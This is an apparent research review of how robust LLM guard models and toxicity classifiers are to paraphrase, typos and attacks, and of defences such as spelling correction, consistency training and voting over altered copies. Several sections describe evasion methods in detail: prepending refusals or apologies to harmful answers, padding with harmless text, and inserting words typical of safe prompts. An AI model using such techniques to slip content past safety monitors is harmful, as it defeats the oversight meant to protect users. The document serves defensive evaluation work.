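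Kezins and colleagues instead measure distance in the space of the classifier's internal representation h. They mark out box-shaped regions that represent harmful messages and check mathematically whether the classifier labels every point in them unsafe. All three toxicity classifiers they trained failed this check, whichever way they drew the boxes. However, there may be no message that produces a given point in a box. The distances also depend on the classifier, so two wordings that are close together for one may be far apart for another.

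Most testers therefore use a procedure instead of a distance. A person or language model writes paraphrases, and a second person or model removes those that change the meaning. The result depends on the writer, the checker and the number of paraphrases.

### Label flips in six guard models

Pinneri and Louizos tested guard models in this way on chatbot answers. The same small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered prompts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset for detecting hate speech, rephrased each answer, and judged whether each new version kept the meaning. Six guard models then scored the original answers and the accepted paraphrases from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). The table shows the label flip rate, which is the share of answers with at least one paraphrase that received a different label from the original.

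| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0.25 or less) | Ambiguous | Confidently safe (0.75 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

Flips in the ambiguous group are unsurprising, because those answers start near the threshold. Flips in the confidently unsafe group are more worrying, because they could let harmful answers through.

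The label flip rate measures a worst case because one changed verdict is enough to count as a flip, though the paraphrases were not chosen to fool the guard. Like the best-of-k failure rate, it rises with the number of paraphrases per answer. This may explain part of the contrast with *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, which counts each paraphrase separately and found that paraphrasing changed at most 1.4% of any guard's verdicts. If each of 15 paraphrases had an independent 1.4% chance of changing the verdict, at least one would do so for 19% of messages.

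The flip rates for confidently unsafe answers also seem to be based on very few answers. Pinneri and Louizos don't give group sizes, but their percentages limit the possible sizes. Of all the answers that Llama Guard 3 8B scored below 0.5, 59.09% flipped. The smallest group that gives this figure is 22 answers, of which 13 flipped, and the next smallest is 44. If the group had 22 answers, at most 22 were confidently unsafe, and the 95% confidence interval for their 50% flip rate is at least as wide as 31% to 69%. The other models' figures fit groups of a few dozen. By contrast, Granite Guardian 8B's rate of 0.06% is possible only with more than 1,500 confidently safe answers. The test is therefore good evidence that ordinary paraphrasing rarely causes false alarms on answers like these, but much weaker evidence of how often it makes classifiers miss harmful ones.

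Even the low rate of false alarms depends on the kind of paraphrase. When Pinneri and Louizos had answers rewritten in styles such as legalese, Shakespearean English and pirate talk, the flip rate among confidently safe answers rose from 0.25% to 6.5% for Llama Guard 3 8B, and from 0.77% to 49% for Granite Guardian 2B. Some users ask chatbots for pirate talk for fun, though few chatbots use it by default.

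Another test used refusals written and checked by people, which largely removes the doubt about meaning. Llama Guard 3 8B scored 19 ways of declining to answer, each paired with many prompts. On average, every refusal scored at least 0.959, so the guard almost always recognised it as safe. But in the worst case across prompts, 12 of the 19 scored over 0.9 lower than a standard refusal to the same prompt.

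### When the meaning drifts

A flip is evidence of an error only if both wordings deserve the same label. To test how well Qwen identifies paraphrases, Pinneri and Louizos ran it on 1,379 sentence pairs whose similarity people had rated from 0 to 5. When they counted a rating of 4 or more as the same meaning, only 64% of the pairs Qwen labeled paraphrases were correct. Their main text reports precision above 90%, but Qwen reached that only under a looser standard of similarity or when they kept just its most confident classifications. Keeping only those classifications discarded 93% of the true paraphrases.

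This check probably understates how well the filter worked. Only a quarter of the benchmark's pairs had the same meaning, while most sentences written as paraphrases presumably keep the original meaning, so a larger share of the paraphrases Qwen accepted would have been correct. Still, a few mistakes can matter a lot when one flip decides the result. If 5% of the accepted paraphrases changed the meaning and each answer had ten paraphrases, about 40% of the answers would have at least one faulty paraphrase.

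Some of the published paraphrases change the meaning of the original. "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard 3 8B's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. Both sentences are harmless in reply to a question about office security, but in reply to one about immigrants, the first is hostile and the second much less so. An official-sounding statement that people must return to their own national jurisdictions became "They should go back to their own country", and the score fell from 0.50 to 0.02. The second sentence is a familiar taunt, so the lower score seems right. A flip rate counts such a change as a failure even if the guard judged both sentences correctly.

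For harmful requests, a better test than similarity is whether an answer to the new wording also fulfils the original request. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* applied this test to requests that a chatbot refused when they were blunt but answered when they were indirect. Two people compared 200 of the answers with the original requests, without knowing that the chatbot might have seen a different wording. Both judged nearly all of them to be usable responses to the original. The rewording had therefore preserved what an attacker would care about. The test only covers requests that the chatbot answers, but a safety classifier matters most for those.

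Drift can also make an attack less effective. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), swapping words for synonyms to disguise known attack prompts lowered their success rate from 4.9% to 1.4%, perhaps because the new wording had weakened them.

### Is robustness to paraphrase a prerequisite for security?

Pinneri and Louizos claim that a guard model must withstand natural variation in language before it can withstand targeted attacks. They do not test this claim, and they state in their conclusion that their work concerns natural variation, not attacks.

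A limited version of the claim holds, because an attacker can also use ordinary errors. If ordinary rewording gets a harmful message past the guard, the guard is not secure against anyone who can reword the message.

But a high flip rate does not prove such a weakness, because it includes flips in both directions. A guard that labels some polite refusals unsafe is inconsistent and annoying, but these errors don't help anyone get a harmful answer past it.

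The claim also concerns security as a whole, not resistance to each attack. A guard can be sensitive to paraphrase and still resist an attack that adds text without rewording anything. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of change on the same answers in *Know Thy Judge* and found such a guard.

### Changes of style and deliberate changes

Eiras and colleagues took 50 harmful and 50 harmless chatbot answers from an existing benchmark and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A person who had not seen the original labels then labelled the rewritten answers, and the two sets of labels agreed at least 99% of the time. This is much stronger evidence than a small model's judgment would be that the correct label stayed the same.

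For the attacks, they left the harmful content in place and added text to the answer. One attack included a request for the guard to return a "safe" verdict, another put a long harmless passage after the answer, and a third put harmless text on both sides. They tested ShieldGemma 9B, Llama Guard 3 8B, WildGuard (a guard model from an academic group) and the classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The table shows the false negative rates.

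| Version of the answer | HarmBench classifier | ShieldGemma 9B | Llama Guard 3 8B | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12% | 50% | 4% | 2% |
| Bulleted list | 14% | 48% | 2% | 2% |
| News report | 24% | 52% | 4% | 2% |
| Story | 36% | 70% | 2% | 12% |
| Request for a "safe" verdict | 12% | 50% | 6% | 2% |
| Long harmless passage after | 24% | 28% | 8% | 100% |
| Harmless text before and after | 12% | 90% | 28% | 100% |

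The HarmBench classifier was the most sensitive to style. It missed 6 of the 50 original harmful answers and 18 when they were rewritten as stories, which raised its false negative rate by 24 percentage points. Yet its false negative rate rose the least under the attacks. WildGuard had the best results on the original answers, and its results barely changed for two of the three styles, but it missed every harmful answer in two of the three attacks. Ranking the four models by their results on style would have put WildGuard near the top, although it was the worst under attack. This is a counterexample to the idea that one test can replace the other, but four models and 50 harmful answers are too few to estimate how closely the two are related.

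The HarmBench classifier's resistance also had limits. Its false negative rate rose to 94% when Eiras and colleagues made the harmless passage much longer. The original passage had the opposite effect on ShieldGemma, lowering its false negative rate from 50% to 28%.

The two groups of changes here differ only in intent. The three additions were fixed texts, the same for every guard, and an attacker can also produce the supposedly natural changes by asking a chatbot to tell its answer as a story.

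### Surface cues as a common cause

In *When Meaning Doesn’t Matter*, an earlier version of their study, Pinneri and Louizos attribute label flips to "spurious features", which are words or styles that often accompany one label in the training data without determining it. A classifier that relies on these features could make errors when text is reworded in ordinary ways, and an attacker could exploit that reliance.

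In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) traced one cue, refusal wording, to its likely source in WildGuard's training data. Of the 21,286 answers to harmful prompts in that data, about half (10,651) are refusals, all labelled harmless. A model trained on this data could learn that any answer that sounds like a refusal is harmless, whatever else it contains.

To test this, they inserted a refusal at the start of harmful answers and left the rest unchanged. At least one of three refusal sentences changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless for 38% of the harmful answers, more than half of those it had originally caught. Three neutral sentences, including one about the capital of France, did so for only 0.7%, so the effect did not come from merely adding text. The effect grew as the refusal became more complete. A two-word fragment changed the verdict for 5% of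 the answers, a full sentence for 21%, and a full sentence with an apology for 38%.

Two guards trained on data with more varied safe answers reacted only slightly more to refusals (5% and 6%) than to neutral sentences (4% and 5%). This supports the explanation, although those guards also differ from WildGuard in other ways.

This kind of failure can happen without an attacker. A chatbot can apologise and then answer anyway, and another training set that Feng, Zang and colleagues examined contains 114 refusals labelled harmful. An attacker can make the combination of apology and answer far more common and choose the most effective wording. GuardReasoner 1B, a guard trained on that second set, changed its verdict to harmless for 10% of harmful answers when one refusal sentence was added, and for 28% when a change caused by any of six sentences was counted.

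Apologies also mislead general-purpose language models that compare answers for safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 of these models pairs of identical answers, with an apology added to the start of one. GPT-4 Turbo rated the answer with the apology safer almost every time, while Command R tended to pick the one without it. In a more realistic comparison of different chatbots' answers, adding an apology to a chatbot's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points, while rewording them at greater length without changing their meaning changed it by less than 2.5 points. Rewording may therefore have little effect unless it adds or removes a cue such as an apology, which would fit the small effect of paraphrase on the agent guards.

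User messages also contain cues. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found that safe prompts in WildGuard's training data are often questions, while harmful ones are often commands. A guard trained on such data can wrongly flag a harmless request because it is phrased as a command. Attackers can also exploit a guard's reliance on cues. Adding words typical of safe prompts to 683 harmful ones increased the number missed by another guard, NemoGuard, from about 40 to 135. WildGuard's misses rose only to 20.

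These cues are hard to give up because they help identify harmful prompts. When Tasawong and colleagues reduced how much words associated with harm influenced WildGuard's verdicts, the share of flagged prompts that were harmful rose from 69% to 75%, but the share of harmful prompts that WildGuard caught fell from 94% to 86%.

Bluntness is a broader cue of the same kind. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 94% of 647 harmful requests in their bluntest wording and 15% in their most indirect. A further experiment measured how Qwen3Guard's internal activations differ between blunt and indirect versions of a request, then added that difference to its activations while it read indirect requests that the chatbot had answered. This raised the share it flagged from 26% to 100% without changing the text. Using a difference calculated from harmless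 requests alone still raised the share to 96%, so the guard was reacting largely to bluntness itself.

Probes that read a language model's activations can depend on single words to a similar degree. A common measure of a probe's accuracy is the probability that it scores a random harmful message above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing telltale words lowered this probability from 1.0 to below 0.10.

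The two tests can give different results even when the failures they look for have a common cause. Turning an answer into a list or a news report seldom adds a refusal, so WildGuard can handle those styles well and still fail when someone puts a refusal in front of a harmful answer. A paraphrase test reveals reliance on a cue only if some paraphrases happen to change it, whereas an attacker can look for the cue and use it every time.

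## Does a defence built for one kind of change protect against the other?

A defence against one kind of change may not protect against the other, even if both failures have the same cause. In image classifiers, training on Gaussian noise made one network harder to attack, but training on ten disturbances barely helped another. For text, developers have four main options. They can correct the spelling before the classifier reads the message, train the classifier to score paraphrases alike, train it on attacks, or run it on randomly altered copies of the message and take a vote of the results. Researchers have often tested each defence only against the kind of change it targets.

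### Correcting the spelling first

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, put a spelling corrector in front of a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. For each word, the corrector uses the first letter, the last letter, an unordered count of the letters in between and the surrounding words to predict which of 10,000 known words the writer meant. The researchers trained it on random typos, in which letters were missing, added, swapped or replaced by a neighbour on the keyboard.

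Their attacker could make the same kinds of change, but only to the inner letters of words with at least four letters. It tried every permitted edit until one changed the classifier's label. A single edit per review lowered the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, from 90.3% to 45.8%. An older classifier that reads whole words started at 79.2% but fell only to 58.6%, because it treats nearly every misspelling as the same unknown word. BERT, like guard models, splits words into pieces, so each misspelling gives it a different input and the attacker has more inputs to try.

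The corrector restored much of BERT's accuracy. How much depended on what it did with words it could not identify.

| Treatment of unidentified words | Words wrong after random typos | Distinct outputs per 100 typos | BERT's accuracy, one chosen edit | BERT's accuracy, two chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corrector | – | – | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Leave them unchanged | 10.2% | 30.3 | 68.0% | 58.5% |
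| Ask a second corrector with a larger vocabulary | 6.9% | 14.7 | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Replace them with a neutral word, "a" | 10.6% | 11.3 | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The second corrector repaired random typos most often, but the neutral word protected slightly better against typos chosen by an attacker. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the number of different texts an attacker can still produce after correction, which is lowest with the neutral word. Swapping inner letters produces no different texts, because the corrector ignores the order of those letters. With the neutral word, BERT's accuracy was 88.3% with or without such swaps.

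Fine-tuning BERT itself on reviews with one random typo each lowered its accuracy under one chosen edit to 41.0%. Adversarial training did little better, at 47.0%. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes adversarial training as a related way of adding altered text to the training data. Both versions of BERT failed on misspellings of words they had not seen misspelled in training. Random typos therefore helped train the corrector, which learns the right word for each misspelling, but not the classifier, which learns only one label per review.

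A corrector can undo a change only if the intended word is still recognisable. This attack never changed a word's first or last letter, but a real attacker could. A euphemism or paraphrase contains no misspelling to correct. The corrector can also damage unaltered text. On a different task, judging whether two sentences mean the same, accuracy on unaltered text fell from 89.0% to 84.0% because the corrector replaced correctly spelled names with the neutral word. In front of a safety classifier, it could remove slang or the name of a drug from the text the classifier reads, while the chatbot still received the original message.

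### Training a guard to score paraphrases alike

Pinneri and Louizos's training method needs no human labels. A guard model scores an answer and its paraphrases, which gives n scores p₁ to pₙ, where 1 means safe. The method picks one target score t for the whole set and trains the guard to reduce the average distance from it:

loss = (|p₁ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n

Using the mean as the target made labels flip less often but pushed scores upwards. Some guards stopped rating any answer as confidently unsafe, and accuracy fell on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human labels. Pinneri and Louizos therefore use a "skew-aware" target. They convert each score to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and use the quartiles to check whether the scores have a long tail on one side. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile. If a few score much lower, it is the 75th. If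 the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th.

If five paraphrases of an answer score 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.90, the mean is 0.37 but the skew-aware target is 0.12, so training pulls the two high scores down towards the other three. This is correct if the answer is harmful. But if the paraphrases of a harmful answer score 0.10, 0.40, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90, the target is 0.88, and training teaches the guard to accept the two wordings it had correctly flagged. The method makes a guard's scores more consistent whether or not most of them are right.

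After training, the average label flip rate fell in all six guards, including from 44.5% to 24.7% in Llama Guard 3 8B. This average gives equal weight to the confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe groups, although the confidently safe group is far larger. Training also moves answers between groups, so the rates before and after training describe different sets of answers.

Another experiment by Pinneri and Louizos shows how much such regrouping can affect the flip rate. They applied temperature scaling, which divides all the log-odds by a constant to make the scores better estimates of probability. This cannot move a score across the 0.5 threshold, so no label changes. Yet the flip rate among ShieldGemma's ambiguous answers fell from 50% to 3%, only because different answers now counted as ambiguous. The paraphrase training did change some labels, since accuracy on BeaverTails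 rose by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points in five guards and fell by 0.1 points in the sixth. But the fall in the flip rate after that training probably overstates the improvement.

Pinneri and Louizos also retested the guards on pirate talk and the other unusual styles, none of which appeared in training.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe answers that flipped, before and after training | Confidently safe answers that flipped, before and after training |
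|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58% → 37% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 85% → 27% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 20% → 17% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 27% → 17% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42% → 18% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 55% → 25% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

All six guards flipped less often from unsafe to safe, the direction an attacker could use, though the groups of confidently unsafe answers are probably small. Three of the six flipped more often from safe to unsafe. Those three became steadier on ordinary paraphrases, but the improvement did not fully extend even to other harmless changes of style.

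Pinneri and Louizos did not test the trained guards under attack. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) applies consistency training to chatbots, using attacks in place of paraphrases. It pairs 100 harmful requests with versions rewritten to get past a chatbot's safety training, and trains the chatbot to refuse both. The test uses 100 other requests in the same format, so it does not cover new kinds of attack.

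### Training on attacks

Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Gamma-Guard*, trained a small add-on for Llama Guard instead of retraining the whole model. They found that attacks already shift the lists of numbers into which the guard first converts a message, and that the shift grows in later layers. The add-on computes a correction to these numbers:

corrected x = x + γΔ(x)

Here Δ is a small neural network and γ is a learned number that starts at or very near zero, so at first the guard behaves as before. Other parts adjust which words the guard gives weight to and smooth rapid variation in the early layers.

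The add-on was trained on 300 ordinary examples and 300 attacked ones, then tested with 12 attack methods on three benchmarks. Some methods add a string to the text, some replace words, and three rewrite whole sentences. The table shows the accuracy of Llama Guard 3 8B, averaged over the 12 methods.

| Benchmark | Under attack, without the add-on | Under attack, with the add-on | Unaltered text, with the add-on |
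|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 3% | 94% | 92% |
| XSTest | 2% | 92% | 92% |
| AdvBench | 22% | 87% | 92% |

Without the add-on, accuracy on unaltered text was 100% by design, because Lv and his co-authors trusted a label only when Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and a human check agreed. The test can therefore show errors that the add-on introduced on unaltered text, but not any that it corrected.

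The add-on worked least well against rewriting. Across the three benchmarks, accuracy averaged 85% under the three sentence-level methods and 93% under the other nine. The training examples came from the same benchmarks and included added strings, replaced words and rewritten text, so the test is weak evidence of how well the add-on handles unfamiliar attacks. Lv and colleagues do not say whether they searched for new attacks against the guard with the add-on in place, as an attacker would. They also report only overall accuracy under attack, so the guard may have learned to flag garbled text regardless of content, as Granite Guardian seems to do. They did not test random typos.

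Young's newly written prompts are a more direct test of unfamiliar attacks, and all ten guards did worse on them than on public prompts. The guards missed 87% of requests framed as business tasks, compared with 8% to 24% of the blunter requests in a public benchmark, depending on the category.

Young suggests choosing guards by how little their accuracy drops on new prompts. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B does best by that standard, falling only from 56% to 50%, but its accuracy was low to begin with. It caught half of all harmful prompts, labelled an eighth of them safe, and gave no usable verdict on the rest. In 11% of its responses, it answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it.

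### Training on altered text in 2026

To stop a guard from treating odd text as harmful, developers can try altering harmless training examples as well as harmful ones. Oblakov and colleagues did this for their small guard model, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, applying eight kinds of alteration to both.

The guard still did worse on altered text. On one set of requests, it missed 4.1% of the harmful ones and flagged 5.3% of the harmless ones. When the developers altered the same requests in eight ways, five of which were used in its training, these rates rose to 12.3% and 13.9%. It missed 30.7% of harmful requests after informal rewriting, which was not used in its training.

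Even a small mismatch between training and test may matter. An earlier version of the classifier missed 67.5% of harmful requests typed with the wrong keyboard layout. The training data simulated this error by turning five Cyrillic letters into punctuation, but the test left those letters unchanged. After the developers fixed the mismatch and rebalanced the training data, the miss rate fell to 12.5%. They did not test the two changes separately, so fixing the mismatch may account for only part of the improvement.

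They also tried six additions to the training data and one change to the training objective. Versions of the guard that caught more altered harmful requests also tended to flag more altered harmless ones. All the versions had 0.6 billion parameters, so a larger model might avoid this trade-off.

Oblakov and colleagues tested the finished guard on attacks, using 156 requests that they had set aside before development. It missed 9.0% of them, including 12 of 120 jailbreaks (requests framed to get around a chatbot's rules), but caught all 22 prompt injections. The set contains no harmless requests, but it does contain 71 harmless replies. The guard flagged 40 of these, compared with only 4% of harmless replies in the main development test. Many of the 71 continue a role-play that an attacker had started, so the guard may have flagged harmless text because it was written in the style of an attack.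 The developers did not test attacks adapted to this guard.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard in commercial use that its operators retrain for each new attack technique. Once they have confirmed a technique and collected at least 30 examples, they use language models to generate training data in the same form, about half harmful and half harmless. This design assumes that training on old techniques will not protect well enough against new ones. For future work, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) suggests improving the training of Anthropic's classifiers with automated searches for attacks and data closer to ordinary traffic. It also suggests targeted synthetic examples to reduce false positives.

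### Voting over altered copies

*CERT-ED* takes the majority vote used for images and adapts it to text. It deletes each word in each copy with probability d, instead of adding Gaussian noise. It also trains the classifier on texts with words deleted, so that the classifier can cope with the gaps.

Suppose an attacker replaces r words. All r replacements disappear from a copy with probability d^r, and that copy could equally have come from the original message. In the worst case, every other copy votes for the wrong label. If a share p of the original message's copies voted for the right one, that share can therefore drop by at most 1 − d^r. With two possible labels, the right one keeps its majority as long as:

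d^r ≥ 1.5 − p

With d = 0.9 and p = 0.99, this holds for up to six replaced words. The limit would still be six even if every copy of the original got the right label. Deleting 95% of the words raises the limit to 13 but leaves the classifier only one word in twenty to read. *CERT-ED* proves that the same condition covers inserted and deleted words.

In tests on five tasks, the median guarantee covered two to eight word edits, and accuracy on unaltered text was 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points lower than an ordinary classifier's. *CERT-ED* also reports attacks in which the attacker could see the voting classifier's confidence. Voting raised a spam filter's accuracy from 36% to 95% when the attacker replaced words with synonyms, and from 80% to 94% when the attacker used chosen misspellings. It helped a film review classifier less, raising accuracy from 8% to 54% under the synonym attack, perhaps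 because a review's verdict can depend on one or two words. These results may overstate the voting classifier's robustness, because an attack counted as failed if it took over ten minutes, and the voting classifier, which labels 100 copies for each answer, is slow to attack.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of words from longer texts, which can lose more without becoming unclear. For the median text, this increased the number of altered versions that the guarantee covers by up to 30 orders of magnitude. A word can be changed in so many ways that, in *CERT-ED*'s results, each additional edit multiplies the number of versions by several million. At that rate, an increase of 30 orders of magnitude corresponds to only four or five more edits.

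*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies voting to language models that refuse harmful requests. The researchers hid random parts of the user's message, left the system's instructions intact, and fine-tuned Llama 3 to judge safety from the incomplete messages. The success rate of attacks that use the model's internals fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The system kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for a method that changes random characters.

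The condition under which Cheng and colleagues guarantee a label is too lenient. They count a label as guaranteed if its lead in the vote exceeds 1 − 2P, where P is the share of copies in which none of the attacker's changes is visible. If P is one half, a label with 60% of the votes passes. But the attacker's changes are visible in the other half of the copies, and if the votes of all those copies switched, the label could be left with 10%. The lead must exceed 2 − 2P, by the same reasoning as for deleted words.

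### Why voting does not stop a rewording

Randomly changing characters in a request works well against an attack that depends on an exact string. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) uses this to derive a guarantee for chatbots. It assumes that the attacker has added a string to the end of a request, and that the string rarely works once at least k of its characters have changed. A reworded request has no such string. If a classifier misses a euphemism, it will probably also miss most copies with a few letters changed, so a vote across those copies will give the same wrong answer.

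The guarantees also cover only a small amount of rewording. Turning "How do I keep bread fresh for a week?" into "What stops a loaf from going stale for seven days?" takes nine word edits, but deleting 90% of the words can guarantee protection against six at most. Deleting that many would also leave about one word of the original question, so this rate is of little use for short chat messages.

Other methods choose random changes that are closer to paraphrase. *SAFER* (2020) classifies a text by a vote over copies with randomly substituted words, and guarantees the result against any combination of replacements from a fixed list of synonyms. *Text-CRS* (2023) recommends random word substitution when the guarantee is meant to cover synonyms. *CluCERT* (2025) hides some words and fills the gaps with words of similar meaning, and describes the result as tolerant of sparse changes to individual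 words. None of these methods covers a new sentence structure or a euphemism missing from the synonym list.

A single edit can reverse what a sentence says. If a guarantee simply counted edits and allowed enough of them to cover free rewording, the classifier would also have to give the original and reversed sentences the same label.

### Which protection carries over

Two of these defences, spelling correction and voting over copies with deleted words, protected against changes chosen by an attacker as well as random ones. Both limit what an attacker can achieve by choosing the changes. The corrector turns many misspellings into the same text, and deletion removes most of the attacker's words before the classifier reads them. Training BERT on random typos did not limit the attacker's choices, and it gave no protection against chosen typos.

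Pinneri and Louizos's guards have not been tested to see whether consistency on paraphrases helps against attack. Evidence is just as scarce in the other direction, since neither Lv and colleagues nor Pruthi and colleagues measured whether a classifier trained on attacks made fewer errors on random typos. Protection against attacks is certain to carry over to random typos only if the classifier withstands every possible typo. Adversarial training on text falls far short of that, as BERT's 47% accuracy under a single chosen edit shows.

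## What practical reasons are there for keeping the categories apart?

Even when one flaw in a classifier causes both kinds of failure, a company may have reasons to manage them separately. Noisy messages and attacks come from different people, their error rates change differently over time, and engineers and lawmakers already distinguish accidents from attacks.

### False alarms among ordinary users

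Most people who make typos or write in dialect want nothing harmful, so most of the errors that benign noise causes are false alarms. Suppose a classifier reads a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a tenth of both the harmful and the harmless messages contain typos. If typos raise the false positive rate from 1% to 2% and the false negative rate from 5% to 10%, they cause about 1,000 extra false alarms but only 5 extra misses. Someone who wants help with a harmful request looks only for misses. Still, one miss can matter more than 200 false alarms, as Anthropic judged when it released its first biology classifier for Fable 5.

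Some groups get more of these false alarms than others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Part of the bias came from the annotators, who called fewer of these tweets offensive when they knew the likely dialect. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. If the same threshold applies to everyone, more harmless messages in the dialect get blocked.

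Guard models can make the same mistake. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested several on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the targeted communities had judged whether each slur was derogatory or reclaimed, meaning that the group used it about itself with pride or affection. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful and nearly every derogatory one. It seems to have reacted to the slur alone, though its developers built it mainly to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The systems in the study generally agreed least with community members about the slur that Black communities have reclaimed.

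The closest evidence on second-language writers comes from software that detects AI-written text. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 test of seven detectors, one of which flagged nearly 98% of English-test essays by Chinese students as machine-written. The detectors rarely misjudged texts by native speakers. Guard models may not have this fault, since a limited vocabulary can make text resemble machine writing without making it resemble a harmful request.

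### When ordinary language causes misses

Classifiers can also miss harm in unfamiliar language. *TWGuard* found that Llama Guard 3 8B flagged only 14 harmless items (2.6%) in Taiwanese text but missed 58 unsafe ones (43.6%). Many of the misses involved local slang or hostility phrased as a casual question.

Sabadin and colleagues tested five systems in eleven languages. They used harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote it in order to object, and hateful sentences without slurs or insults. The table shows results for two of the guard models in four of the languages.

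| Language | Harmless flagged, Qwen3Guard 8B | Hateful missed, Qwen3Guard 8B | Harmless flagged, PolyGuard | Hateful missed, PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| German | 31% | 16% | 65% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Qwen3Guard missed over three quarters of the hateful sentences in Hindi, but judged by false alarms alone, it would seem to serve Hindi writers best. Everyday messages would probably cause fewer false alarms than these deliberately difficult ones. The guards were also tested outside their intended task, which is to judge requests to chatbots. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds moderation systems.

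A harmless user's language can even help someone else's attack succeed. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* translated the requests that users gave an AI agent but left the agent's actions unchanged. Several open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters blocked a larger share of harmless actions after translation, by up to 5 percentage points. For a guard with 9 billion parameters, the attack detection rate fell by 7.4 points when the request was in Amharic.

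Sabadin and colleagues argue that false alarms and misses share a cause, because classifiers judge a message by its wording instead of by what it does. Reducing one can then increase the other. Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's hate-speech policy that reclaimed language is allowed. The average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the change made real abuse easier to miss.

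Noisy messages and attacks come from different people, which is a reason to set separate goals, such as a limit on false alarms for each dialect and a limit on misses under attack. The difference also calls for different expertise, since speakers of a dialect are best placed to label its harmless uses. But it is a poor reason for teams to work in isolation, because they would be adjusting the same classifier and often the same threshold. It also doesn't imply that noise robustness and attack robustness are independent, since the same flaw can affect messages from both groups.

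### False alarms caused by an attacker

Some attackers want false alarms. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether slight changes to harmless photographs could make guard models block them. Each colour value could change by at most 8 or 16 steps out of 255, and the researchers paired the photographs with requests that real users might make. The four guards, which judge images and text together, flagged at most 0.4% of the unaltered images and between 70% and 86% of the altered ones. The first figure is low partly because the researchers replaced any request that set off a guard on an unaltered image.

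Shi and colleagues describe a scenario in which an attacker posts altered images online and people unaware of the attack use them in their own requests. The sender is harmless even though the alteration is an attack. The attacker might be a competitor who wants the service to look unreliable. Repeated false alarms might also lead users to switch off the guard.

The attack requires a copy of the guard model, and images altered to trigger one guard triggered the others less than 4% of the time. Ordinary image processing gave only limited protection. JPEG compression lowered the attack's success rate against Llama Guard 3 Vision from 78% to 71%, and smoothing the image lowered it to 61%.

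Noise therefore tends to cause false alarms and attacks tend to cause misses, but not always. A company needs limits on both errors, for ordinary messages and for attacks. The four guards flagged almost none of the unaltered images, so checking the false-alarm rate among ordinary users would not have revealed this weakness. This is a reason to test robustness to noise and to attacks separately, even when the concern is the same type of error.

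### Error rates that last and error rates that expire

People do not choose their typos based on how the classifier will respond, so a tester can estimate the error rate under typos from a random sample and calculate how precise the estimate is. If a classifier mislabels 20 of 1,000 randomly sampled messages with typos, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%. The estimate should still hold next month if people keep making the same kinds of typos in the same kinds of messages.

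A tester can also work out in advance how large the sample should be. Sabadin and colleagues consider a classifier with an error rate of 10% in most languages. About 200 test cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting one language where the rate is 10 points higher, while detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 800. With smaller samples, chance differences can look like unfair treatment. If the true error rate were 10% in each of ten languages, the gap between the best and worst results would still average 9.2 points in a test with 100 cases per language.

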